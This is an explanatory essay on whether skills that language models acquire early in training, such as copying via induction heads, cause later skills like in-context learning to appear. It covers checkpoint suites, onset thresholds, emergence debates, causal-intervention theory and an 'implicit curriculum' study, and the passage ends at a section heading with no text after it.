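# Does learning one capability during training cause a later one to appear?

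## Training runs, checkpoints and skills

A neural network acquires different skills at different times during training. A language model can usually repeat a string of letters well before it can do arithmetic in several steps. An earlier skill may help bring about a later one, or the two may be unrelated and one simply easier to learn. The difference matters to developers who choose training data and to anyone who hopes to forecast a dangerous capability from the harmless ones that came before it. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so it helps to know how developers train them and how researchers decide when a model has acquired a skill.

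### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. In a training step, the program changes the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) by a small amount, in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text.

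A capability, or skill, is something a model can do, as measured by its success on a defined set of tasks. Developers don't have to specify which skills a model should learn during this training. Copying, grammar and arithmetic each make some text easier to predict, and training reinforces whatever lowers the loss.

Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a broad mass of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence of stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" added 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further stage used 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of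 data. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, an automatic procedure scores them, and the model is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training stages overlap in the skills they teach. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining text to prepare the model for later training. A skill that first appears during reinforcement learning may therefore have begun to develop about a hundred billion tokens earlier.

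### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can test it like a finished model, examine its internals, or resume training from it with something changed. Developers who publish a model's weights often publish only the final set, so this kind of research relies on a few public suites of checkpoints.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (weights), and 154 checkpoints for each. The first checkpoint is the untrained network, the next ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 come from every thousandth step. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. The team also published the data and its exact order, so anyone can reconstruct what data a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.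 Researchers can also change the data and retrain to test the effect. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run with most of the masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the resulting models showed less gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it.

It is impossible to tell from a single training run how much of the result was due to chance. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seed repeat the same experiment. Pythia originally had one run per model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, along with about 7,000 checkpoints. Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.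 But runs of the same size agreed much less on individual questions, ending at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Timing depends on the seed too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these models a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and checked when in training each model could supply the missing token. Models of the same size first succeeded at scattered points in training. Some smaller models never did, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. A single seed is therefore weak evidence that one skill precedes another by a few thousand steps.

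The OLMo suites are closer to current practice, since their checkpoints cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's developers ran midtraining several times with the data in different orders, and for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters they merged the results into one. The merged model is therefore not the endpoint of any single run, so anyone who wants a continuous series of checkpoints has to pick one of the orderings.

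### Behaviour, mechanism and data

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers, each containing several attention heads. An attention head scores the tokens so far by their relevance to the current position and brings information to that position from the tokens with high scores. One head might always give the highest score to the token just before the current one, while another might give it to the subject of the sentence. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads, in 6 layers of 8, and the 12-billion-parameter one has 1,440.

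Attention heads can work in sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a prompt that reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" now carries information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer uses that information to find "sat" and raises its probability as the next token. This later head is called an induction head. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training text.

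The word "copying" can refer to a behaviour, to the mechanism behind it, or loosely to the training data that teaches it. The behaviour is continuing a repeated passage correctly, which a test can measure without examining the network's internals. The mechanism is the pair of attention heads. The data is text in which names and phrases recur, so copying lowers the loss. Evidence about one of these is not automatically evidence about the others, because a model might copy through a different mechanism, or have the right heads and still fail a badly worded test.

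Baherwani and colleagues linked mechanism to behaviour more directly by taking the attention patterns of a model just after it had learned a task and imposing them on the checkpoint just before. Changing 16 heads this way at test time, without further training, recovered most of the missing performance. But even a behaviour as simple as copying does not correspond to one fixed set of heads, since the 16 that mattered most for one example only partly matched those for another. In the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap averaged 23%, compared with 5% by chance.

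### When does a skill begin?

The onset of a skill is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold, such as 50% of answers correct. The definition sounds harmless. Here is an invented accuracy curve for one skill over the first 8,000 steps of a run:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3% | 11% | 34% | 56% | 64% | 71% | 83% | 90% |

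The first skill's onset is step 4,000 at a threshold of 50% and step 7,000 at 80%. Suppose a second skill jumps from 5% to 95% between steps 5,000 and 6,000, so its onset is step 6,000 at either threshold. The first skill then comes before the second at the 50% threshold and after it at 80%, although the model is the same. If only every fourth checkpoint is saved, the 80% threshold puts both onsets at step 8,000, which hides their order.

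*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured when models from several families learned dozens of small tasks during training, then compared the order across models. When a task counted as learned at 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When the threshold was instead half of the best accuracy a given model reached on the task, the average fell to 0.53, and the correlation for one pair of models fell to 0.09. Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative threshold is misleading because a weak model that never gets beyond 10% passes it at 5%, when it can barely do the task. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the high correlation still depends on using one.

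One of the arithmetic tasks in this study has only ten questions, so one lucky answer raises accuracy by ten percentage points, and a model may first cross the threshold by chance. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues tested a variant that required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. The average correlation in that variant was 0.79.

How closely a study spaces its checkpoints depends partly on how long each one takes to test. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 checkpoints for the smallest Pythia model and 20 for the others. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses closely spaced checkpoints up to step 1,000, then one at step 3,000 and one every 10,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) after that. Drawing on earlier work, van der Wal and colleagues place the formation of several known mechanisms, including induction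 heads, between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The 2026 paper has only two checkpoints in that range, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so two skills that arose there a thousand steps apart could easily seem simultaneous.

Baherwani and colleagues kept the fine spacing between checkpoints but used a binary search so that they had to test fewer of them. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half must contain the onset, and so on. This method assumes that a model keeps a skill once it has it, and they checked that assumption. They estimated the onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one before it, since the true onset could lie anywhere between the two.

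### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Some accuracy curves stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, and for a while researchers disagreed over whether such jumps were real. The dispute began over jumps that appeared as models got larger, not as training went on. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

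A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the scoring could produce the jump. Suppose an answer counts only if all of its L tokens are right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance of a correct answer is then p multiplied by itself L times:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model whose chance of getting each token right rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 will see its accuracy rise from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match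 scoring can hide gradual gains, though they doubted that it fully explained emergence.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores intermediate checkpoints by the probability they assign to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the random seed. They randomly reset the top of a small pretrained model 80 times and trained each copy on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured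 loss instead of accuracy.

Baherwani and colleagues also saw the probability of the correct token stay tiny and then jump from one checkpoint to the next in the Pythia runs. Neighbouring checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that took 800 steps would look just as sudden as one that took eight. Some jumps are therefore real changes in what a model can do, at least at the resolution of the checkpoints, while others come from how the score is calculated, and an accuracy curve alone is not enough to distinguish them.

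### Copying first, tasks later

A trained model given the prompt "hello → bonjour, cat → chat, dog →" will very likely continue with "chien". Two examples are enough for it to identify the task as translation into French, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. In the models that Liu and colleagues followed, copying was among the very first skills to pass the threshold, and translation from examples came much later. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning more broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and found that it rose sharply just as the induction heads formed.

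Learning to copy may help a model develop the ability to learn from examples. An attention head that can find an earlier "cat" and retrieve what followed it looks useful for matching a new word to a pattern in the prompt. If learning from examples does build on copying, a model that had never learned to copy would develop the ability later, less well, or not at all. But a model could also learn the two skills separately from text full of repetition and parallel structure, and learn copying first only because it is simpler. The checkpoints of an ordinary run would show the same order in either case.

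## What it means for one skill to cause another

To find out whether copying helps a model learn from examples, researchers have to interfere with training. They could stop some models from learning to copy, train others normally, and compare when each group learns to use examples. This comparison also gives a definition of the causal claim. The philosopher James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, describes the idea behind it: roughly, if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way is a way to change the second. For an earlier skill A and a later skill B, the effect of blocking A on the onset of B is

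$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[T_B \mid do(A = \text{blocked})] - \mathbb{E}[T_B \mid do(A = \text{free})]$$

Here $T_B$ is the training step at which B appears. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which researchers estimate by averaging over runs with different seeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". The $do()$ notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a condition that someone imposed on the run rather than observed. In the "blocked" runs the experimenters keep the model from acquiring A, and in the "free" runs they leave A alone. The model size, the rest of the data and the number of steps are the same in both. If B appears at step 9,000 on average in the blocked runs and at step 6,000 in the free ones, Δ is 3,000 steps.

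Woodward uses a barometer to explain why imposing a condition differs from observing it. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, in ordinary training runs, a well-chosen learning rate (the size of each weight update) could make both copying and learning from examples appear earlier. Runs where copying appeared early would then also show early learning from examples, even if blocking copying had no effect on learning from examples.

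Some of the blocked runs may end before B appears, which leaves the average onset undefined. Experimenters can then use the run's last step in place of the missing onset and report how often B failed to appear. Suppose B appears at step 6,000 on average in the free runs, while half of the blocked runs acquire it at step 8,000 and the other half still lack it at step 20,000, when training ends. The blocked average is then 14,000, so the average delay is at least 8,000 steps.

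### Six ways two skills can be related

| Relation of A to B | Example | What happens to B if experimenters block A |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor: A regularly appears first | Models copy before they translate from examples | The order alone does not settle it |
| Prerequisite: B does not appear without A | Attending to grammatically related words, then judging difficult grammar | B does not appear in the training studied |
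| Facilitator: A helps, but B can do without it | Knowing French, then learning Italian | B appears later or needs more data |
| Shared cause: something else produces both | Closing brackets and explaining error messages, both learned from programming forums | Nothing |
| Part of a whole: doing B includes doing A | Addition inside long multiplication | The model fails wherever B calls for A |
| Competitor: A holds B back | Memorising sums instead of learning a general method of addition | B appears sooner |

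In the grammar example, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*) suppressed this kind of attention during training, and the harder grammatical skills did not develop. The examples for facilitator, shared cause and competitor are hypothetical. Memorised sums could hold back a general method because training changes the weights only where there is loss left to reduce. If a model has already memorised every sum in its data, learning to carry digits would barely reduce its loss.

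The label "precursor" describes only the order in which skills appear, so a precursor may also be a prerequisite, a facilitator or a competitor. The other labels depend on the training set-up, since a skill that is necessary with one mixture of data may be only helpful with another.

Skill A can affect skill B even when its total effect is zero, because it could bring B forward by 1,000 training steps in one way and delay it by 1,000 in another. For similar reasons, A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. So even if A speeds up B and B speeds up C, finding out whether A speeds up C takes a separate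 experiment.

### Parts of a skill and help in learning it

Long multiplication finds 47 × 36 by multiplying 47 by 6 to get 282 and by 30 to get 1,410, then adding the two to get 1,692. A model that follows this method but can't add will give the wrong answer, however well it learned the other steps. This dependence comes from the definition of the method, not from training. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, make a similar point about right triangles. A bigger triangle has longer legs and a longer hypotenuse, but the longer legs don't cause the longer hypotenuse.

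Learning addition might also make long multiplication easier to learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program might score only the final answer. If the model adds reliably, a wrong answer means it made a mistake in the multiplication steps, so the score is more useful for learning those steps. Final answers are a poor test of this effect, because a model that can't add gets them wrong even if it has learned the multiplication steps. Experimenters could instead let a calculator do the additions for every model and compare how soon each one learns to produce the partial products, 282 and 1,410. If the models that can add learn to do this sooner, addition is a facilitator of long multiplication as well as a part of it.

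Some skills that appear to be prerequisites for another skill may instead be parts of it. Chen and colleagues compare grammar with a chess test that required finding a checkmating move. Only large models could do this, but models had been getting steadily better at offering legal moves before reaching that size. The test's designers suggested that finding checkmate depended on making legal moves. But every checkmating move is legal, so the rules of chess alone account for at least some of that dependence.

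### When B arrives by another route

If experimenters block A and B still appears on time, the formula gives an effect of zero, even though B may have developed out of A in ordinary runs. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. We still want to say that her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

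Halpern solves this by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw fails the same test, because Suzy's rock hit the bottle and would have broken it whatever Billy did. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) builds a more general definition around the same step.

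To apply this test to skills, experimenters need four groups of runs. These onsets for B are invented:

| | Backup route open | Backup route closed |
|---|---|---|
| A free | step 6,000 | step 6,000 |
| A blocked | step 6,000 | never |

A seems irrelevant to B while the backup route is open, but B needs A once that route is closed. If the backup was inactive in the ordinary runs, A was an actual cause of B in those runs, even though B could have appeared without A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes geneticists using the same approach when one set of genes takes over from another. They first keep the backup genes inactive and vary the main ones, then disable the main ones and vary the backup genes.

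Sometimes both routes are active and either alone would be enough. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by both a lightning strike and a dropped match. Under his definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Experimenters would have to block both routes to see any effect.

Neural networks do have backups. Mueller points to attention heads that take over a function when researchers disable the head that normally performs it. Tests that disable one component at a time can therefore miss causes, and a large network has too many combinations of components to test them all. Measuring onset helps because a backup route may be slower. If B takes 2,000 more steps to develop without A, the formula gives that delay, while a test of the final model would show no difference.

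Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as one man's smoking having caused his cancer. The formula expresses a general claim about the average run. A developer who wants to prevent B by blocking A needs this kind of claim, since the plan fails if B appears anyway. Someone explaining how B developed in one particular run needs to know the actual cause.

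### When B is waiting for something else

Experimenters can also do the opposite and give a model skill A early. B may not come any sooner, even if it depends on A. Suppose B appears once the model has acquired A and has also seen enough data for B:

$$T_B = \max(T_A, T_D)$$

$T_A$ is the onset of A, and $T_D$ is the step by which the model has seen enough of B's data. If A appears at step 2,000 and the data is sufficient at step 6,000, B appears at step 6,000. Installing A at step 500 or delaying it to step 5,000 does not change when B appears. Delaying A to step 9,000 delays B by 3,000 steps, and permanently blocking A prevents B from appearing. A is a prerequisite for B in this example, but an experiment that only made A appear earlier would find no effect on B.

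Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen copying in models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the two smaller sizes, copying heads formed in earlier layers than with ordinary text alone, but the models got hardly any better at tasks with examples in the prompt. At 500 million parameters, the average score on 14 benchmarks was 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without them. Perhaps getting better at these tasks depended on something other than copying. But Sabry and Belz examined the attention heads only at the final checkpoint, so it isn't clear that the snippets made the models learn to copy sooner.

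### Why nobody can set a skill directly

The formula treats skill A as something with an on/off switch. In reality, a skill depends on many weights that also do other things. Experimenters have to change something else, and each option can affect B directly:

- **Data.** Removing text with repeated passages makes copying harder to learn, but it also removes song lyrics, contracts and computer code that may teach B.
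- **Loss.** A penalty on one pattern of attention also changes weights that B may use.
- **Architecture.** A network whose heads can't work in sequence can't form induction heads, but it also can't form other mechanisms that take two steps.
- **Weights.** Resetting the heads that copy erases whatever else those heads did, and further training may rebuild the copying.

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Hernán and Taubman's objection to calling obesity a cause of death. People can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and the effect on mortality may depend on which they choose. Hernán and Taubman conclude that a causal claim about obesity is too vague unless it specifies an intervention. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, disagrees. He argues that $do(x)$ describes an ideal intervention, which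 has a meaning even when nobody can carry it out. In his view, it also provides information about the effects of things people can change.

A skill score can also be ambiguous, as total cholesterol is. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which raises the risk. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* explains that two people with the same total may therefore face different risks. Similarly, one model might score 80% on addition by memorising sums and another by carrying digits, and perhaps only the second would find long multiplication easier to learn. Even if Pearl is right that the general claim is meaningful, an experimenter has to say how they blocked or installed the skill, and the result applies first of all to that method. Another option is to define dependence in terms of data, which people can change directly. Under Skill-It,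 a method for choosing training data, B depends on A if training on A's examples reduces how many examples of B a model needs.

### What a clean intervention would need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for a clean intervention, which Woodward developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. For an experiment that blocks A to measure the effect on B, they amount to the following:

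1. The intervention alone determines whether the model has A. Experimenters need to keep testing for A during the run, since the model may learn it by another mechanism.
2. The intervention affects B only through A. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because of a placebo effect and not because of the drug.
3. Nothing that influences B in some other way also determines which runs get the intervention. If experimenters blocked A only in runs that were already going badly, B would probably have been late anyway.
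4. The other causes of B stay the same, including the amount of data for B.

The third condition is easy to meet in machine learning because experimenters can run every seed with and without the intervention, but the second is much harder. Sabry and Belz kept total computation fixed, so their snippets replaced ordinary text. At 130 million parameters, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.8 to 25.8. As they acknowledge, the loss of ordinary text could have cancelled out any benefit from better copying.

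They also trained models on snippets whose second half repeated the first in reverse order. These snippets took up the same space without giving practice in forward copying, and perplexity was 26.2. The similar figure suggests that most of the harm came from replacing ordinary text with random tokens, not from copying itself. A control like this helps estimate a side effect but does not remove it.

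In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychologists face similar obstacles. Their interventions tend to be "fat-handed" (they change several things at once) and "soft" (they influence the supposed cause without cutting it off from its usual causes). The copying snippets were fat-handed because they displaced other text, and soft because the remaining ordinary text still taught the models to copy. Researchers can partly work around these problems by blocking A with two methods that have different side effects. If both delay B by a similar amount, the loss of A is a more likely explanation than either side effect.

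### Needed for learning or used now

A training-time intervention changes how a model learns. In a test-time intervention, researchers disable a component of a trained model while it answers questions and see which skills suffer. Chen and colleagues point out that this shows only whether the model needs the component to use a skill, not whether it needed the component to learn that skill.

A brain pathway can be needed to learn a skill but not to perform it afterwards. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, trained rats to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. Before training some of the rats, they silenced neurons connecting the motor cortex to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain involved in movement. None of these rats mastered the task within 30,000 attempts, while all the control rats did, after about 18,600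 on average. But silencing the same pathway in rats that had already learned the task did not affect their performance, so testing only trained rats could have made the pathway seem unimportant.

A network might likewise need copying while it learns another skill but later stop relying on it. It might also rely on copying after training without having needed it to learn the skill. Sabry and Belz disabled the strongest 2% of copying heads in each layer of their billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. Average accuracy on a set of tasks with examples in the prompt fell by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% when they disabled the same number of random heads. This shows that the trained model uses its copying heads for these tasks. But a model that could never form such heads might have learned the tasks another way, and only an experiment that suppresses copying during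 training can test that.

Adding a mechanism at test time has the same limitation. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed attention patterns from later in training on an earlier checkpoint, they identified what the checkpoint lacked for the task being tested. To learn whether those patterns also help a model acquire its next skill, they would have had to install them and then continue training.

The two kinds of intervention also leave different amounts of time for a backup to develop. When researchers disable a head at test time, only a mechanism already in the weights can take over. After a training-time intervention, the model may have thousands of steps to build a new one. Blocking A might therefore seem to prevent B in a short run, even if B would appear later in a longer one.

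## What the order in which skills appear can show

Most evidence about the order of skills comes from training runs in which researchers did not block or install any skill or mechanism. They test a series of checkpoints, note when each skill appears, and compare the order across models. Olsson and colleagues saw copying heads form just as models got better at using context, but conceded that the timing alone did not prove a causal link, because other mechanisms might have formed then too. Liu and colleagues cite later checkpoint studies with a similar limitation. In one, by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), models learned mathematical skills in roughly the order that schools teach them, although the training data came in random order. Each skill may build on the one before, or schools and models may both just start with easier skills.

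### The implicit curriculum

Liu and colleagues proposed that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn simple skills before the tasks that combine them, and the order is much the same in every model. To test this, they wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", capitalising a letter or translating "hola" into English. Another 38 tasks chained such steps together. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and reverses the result to give "olleh".

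The models came from four families (Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, and counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 80%. Copying came first, then switching between upper and lower case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation. The harder reasoning tasks and many composite tasks came last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Even Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, had a correlation of 0.87.

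Some of this agreement depends on how the study scored onsets. The correlations are much lower when the threshold is relative to each model's best score, as described earlier. All the tasks that a model never learned also share last place in its ranking. If two models fail the same twenty hard tasks, their rankings will therefore seem to match on those tasks, although neither run shows which of the twenty would be learned first.

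The evidence that composites follow their components is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was made from. The other 22 cases (29%) broke the expected order. In the study's terms, 19 were weak inversions, where the composite came before one of its two components, and 3 were strong inversions, where it came before both.

"No earlier" includes ties, so ties count as the right order. Twenty billion tokens is about 9,500 training steps for a Pythia model, so a component and a composite that appeared thousands of steps apart could have the same onset. They also tie if the model never learned either one, and most of the composites that involved reversing a word stayed at or near zero throughout training. A stricter count would include only the cases where the component clearly came first.

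All three strong inversions involved the task of giving a first letter. The simple version uses whole sentences, so the answer to "the cat went up the tree" is "t". The composite versions mostly start from a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", for which the answer is a lowercase "a". Finding the first letter of a word may be easier than finding the first letter of a sentence. If so, the "component" is harder than the corresponding step in the composite. A model might also skip a step. If it has to translate "music" into French and give the first letter of the result, it can answer "m" without knowing any French.

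Liu and colleagues say that their dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not how a model solves them. A model may have seen "RUNNING" often enough to produce it directly from "run", without first forming "running". They cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that models solve some composite tasks step by step and others directly.

### Predicting one learning curve from others

The study's third claim is that tasks which a model represents in similar ways also have similar learning curves. To get a representation of a task, Liu and colleagues gave the model prompts containing examples of it. They recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and averaged it over the prompts that the model answered correctly. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, for each task. (For one model they used the output of selected attention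 heads instead.)

They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy from the other tasks:

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_j w_j \, a_j(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at training step $t$, and $\hat{a}_c(t)$ is the predicted accuracy on the held-out task. The weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are and stay fixed throughout training. If only two tasks had nonzero weights, 0.7 and 0.3, and a model scored 60% and 40% on them at some step, the predicted accuracy at that step would be 54%.

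For 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, where 1 is a perfect match in shape, averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it was 0.99 for turning French words into capitalised English ones but only 0.51 for turning English words into capitalised French ones. The predicted accuracy was typically off by between 7 and 20 percentage points.

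The prediction for a given step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step, and the vector for the missing task comes from prompts that a model has already answered correctly, so these predictions don't forecast later training. A good prediction also doesn't show whether one task helped a model learn another. Translating French to capitalised English and translating French to lower-case English both require French vocabulary, so their curves should rise together even if practice at one never improves the other.

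When the team used only simple tasks to predict composite ones, the average error rose in every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points, but the shape of the predicted curves often matched about as well. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the average error rose from 10 to 24 points, while the squared correlation rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. The predicted curves therefore rose at about the right time but to the wrong height. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something that their components lack. Part of it may be simple arithmetic.

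### Why composite tasks come later anyway

Suppose a model forms plurals correctly 80% of the time and capitalises words correctly 80% of the time, and that its mistakes in one are independent of its mistakes in the other. It will then turn "child" into "CHILDREN" correctly 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Both components have passed an 80% threshold, but the composite hasn't. Here are invented accuracies for a whole run:

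| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 30% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| Capitals | 40% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 95% |
| Both | 12% | 39% | 64% | 75% | 81% | 89% |

The components appear at step 3,000 and the composite at step 5,000. In this example, neither component made the other easier to learn, and combining them took no learning. The composite appears later only because its accuracy is the product of the two component accuracies. For the composite to reach 80%, each component has to reach about 89%, or about 93% if there are three components.

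The mistakes need not be independent. If a model fails on the same words in both tasks, perhaps because they are rare, its composite accuracy could be as high as 80%. If it never fails on the same word in both tasks, its composite accuracy falls to 60%. But as long as the composite requires both steps and the component tests measure those same steps, its accuracy can't exceed the weaker component's. The composite therefore can't reach any accuracy threshold before either component does, though it may reach one at the same time.

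Tasks built out of parts should produce the 54 cases in the expected order whether or not learning the parts helps the model learn the whole. The 22 inversions are more informative because this arithmetic rules them out. Each one means that the model reached the answer by another route, that the component test measured something harder than the intended step, or that a noisy score crossed the threshold by luck. Passing the component test was not a prerequisite for the composite in any of these cases. The frequency of inversions also matters to anyone who wants to use an early skill as a warning of a later one.

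Researchers could learn more from composite tasks by comparing a model's accuracy on the whole task with the product of its accuracies on the component steps at each checkpoint. If the product is 81% and accuracy on the whole task is 80%, the model can combine the steps as soon as it has learned them. If accuracy on the whole task is only 20%, combining the steps is a separate skill that the model still has to learn. To find out whether knowing the steps speeds up learning to combine them, researchers would still have to change when a model learns the steps.

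### Why unrelated skills keep their order

The arithmetic applies only when one task contains the other. Models consistently learn to copy before they learn to name capital cities, though copying is not obviously part of naming a capital. A simple explanation is that some skills are easier to learn or appear more often in the training data, and that all models are trained on roughly the same mixture of easy and hard material.

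*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) models how a set of artificial skills is learned. Each skill involves telling whether a particular small group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Some skills are common in the training data and others are progressively rarer. In the mathematical model, each skill improves along its own S-shaped curve, at a speed that depends on how often it occurs, and no skill helps with any other. If the skills start out weak enough, the model finishes learning the most common one before it makes much progress on the next, and this pattern continues through the rarer skills. If a skill that occurs once in a hundred examples appears at step 1,000, one that occurs once in four hundred would appear at about step 4,000. Every run would follow the same order, which could make each skill look as if it depended on the one before.

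When skills are equally hard, the fixed order disappears. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a puzzle with 16 binary digits of input and 16 of output. Each output digit depended on whether three particular input digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. This made 16 separate skills of about the same difficulty. The networks learned them in sudden steps, and the order varied with the random seed. A stable order in a language model is therefore evidence that the skills differ in some way, but a difference in difficulty is enough to produce it.

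Real transformers provide many examples of reliable precursors. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. In all seven models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. The output of a function-vector head encodes which task the examples in a prompt show. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained models of six sizes with three seeds each. The onset of hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but easy tasks always emerged early and hard ones late.

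The same study found that a change in the geometry of the models' internal representations preceded the onset of the hard task in all 54 cases. But any event that reliably happens early in training would also precede skills that reliably appear late, whether or not it caused them. Adding more hard tasks or more seeds would raise the count without making a causal link more likely.

### Imposing later attention patterns on an earlier checkpoint

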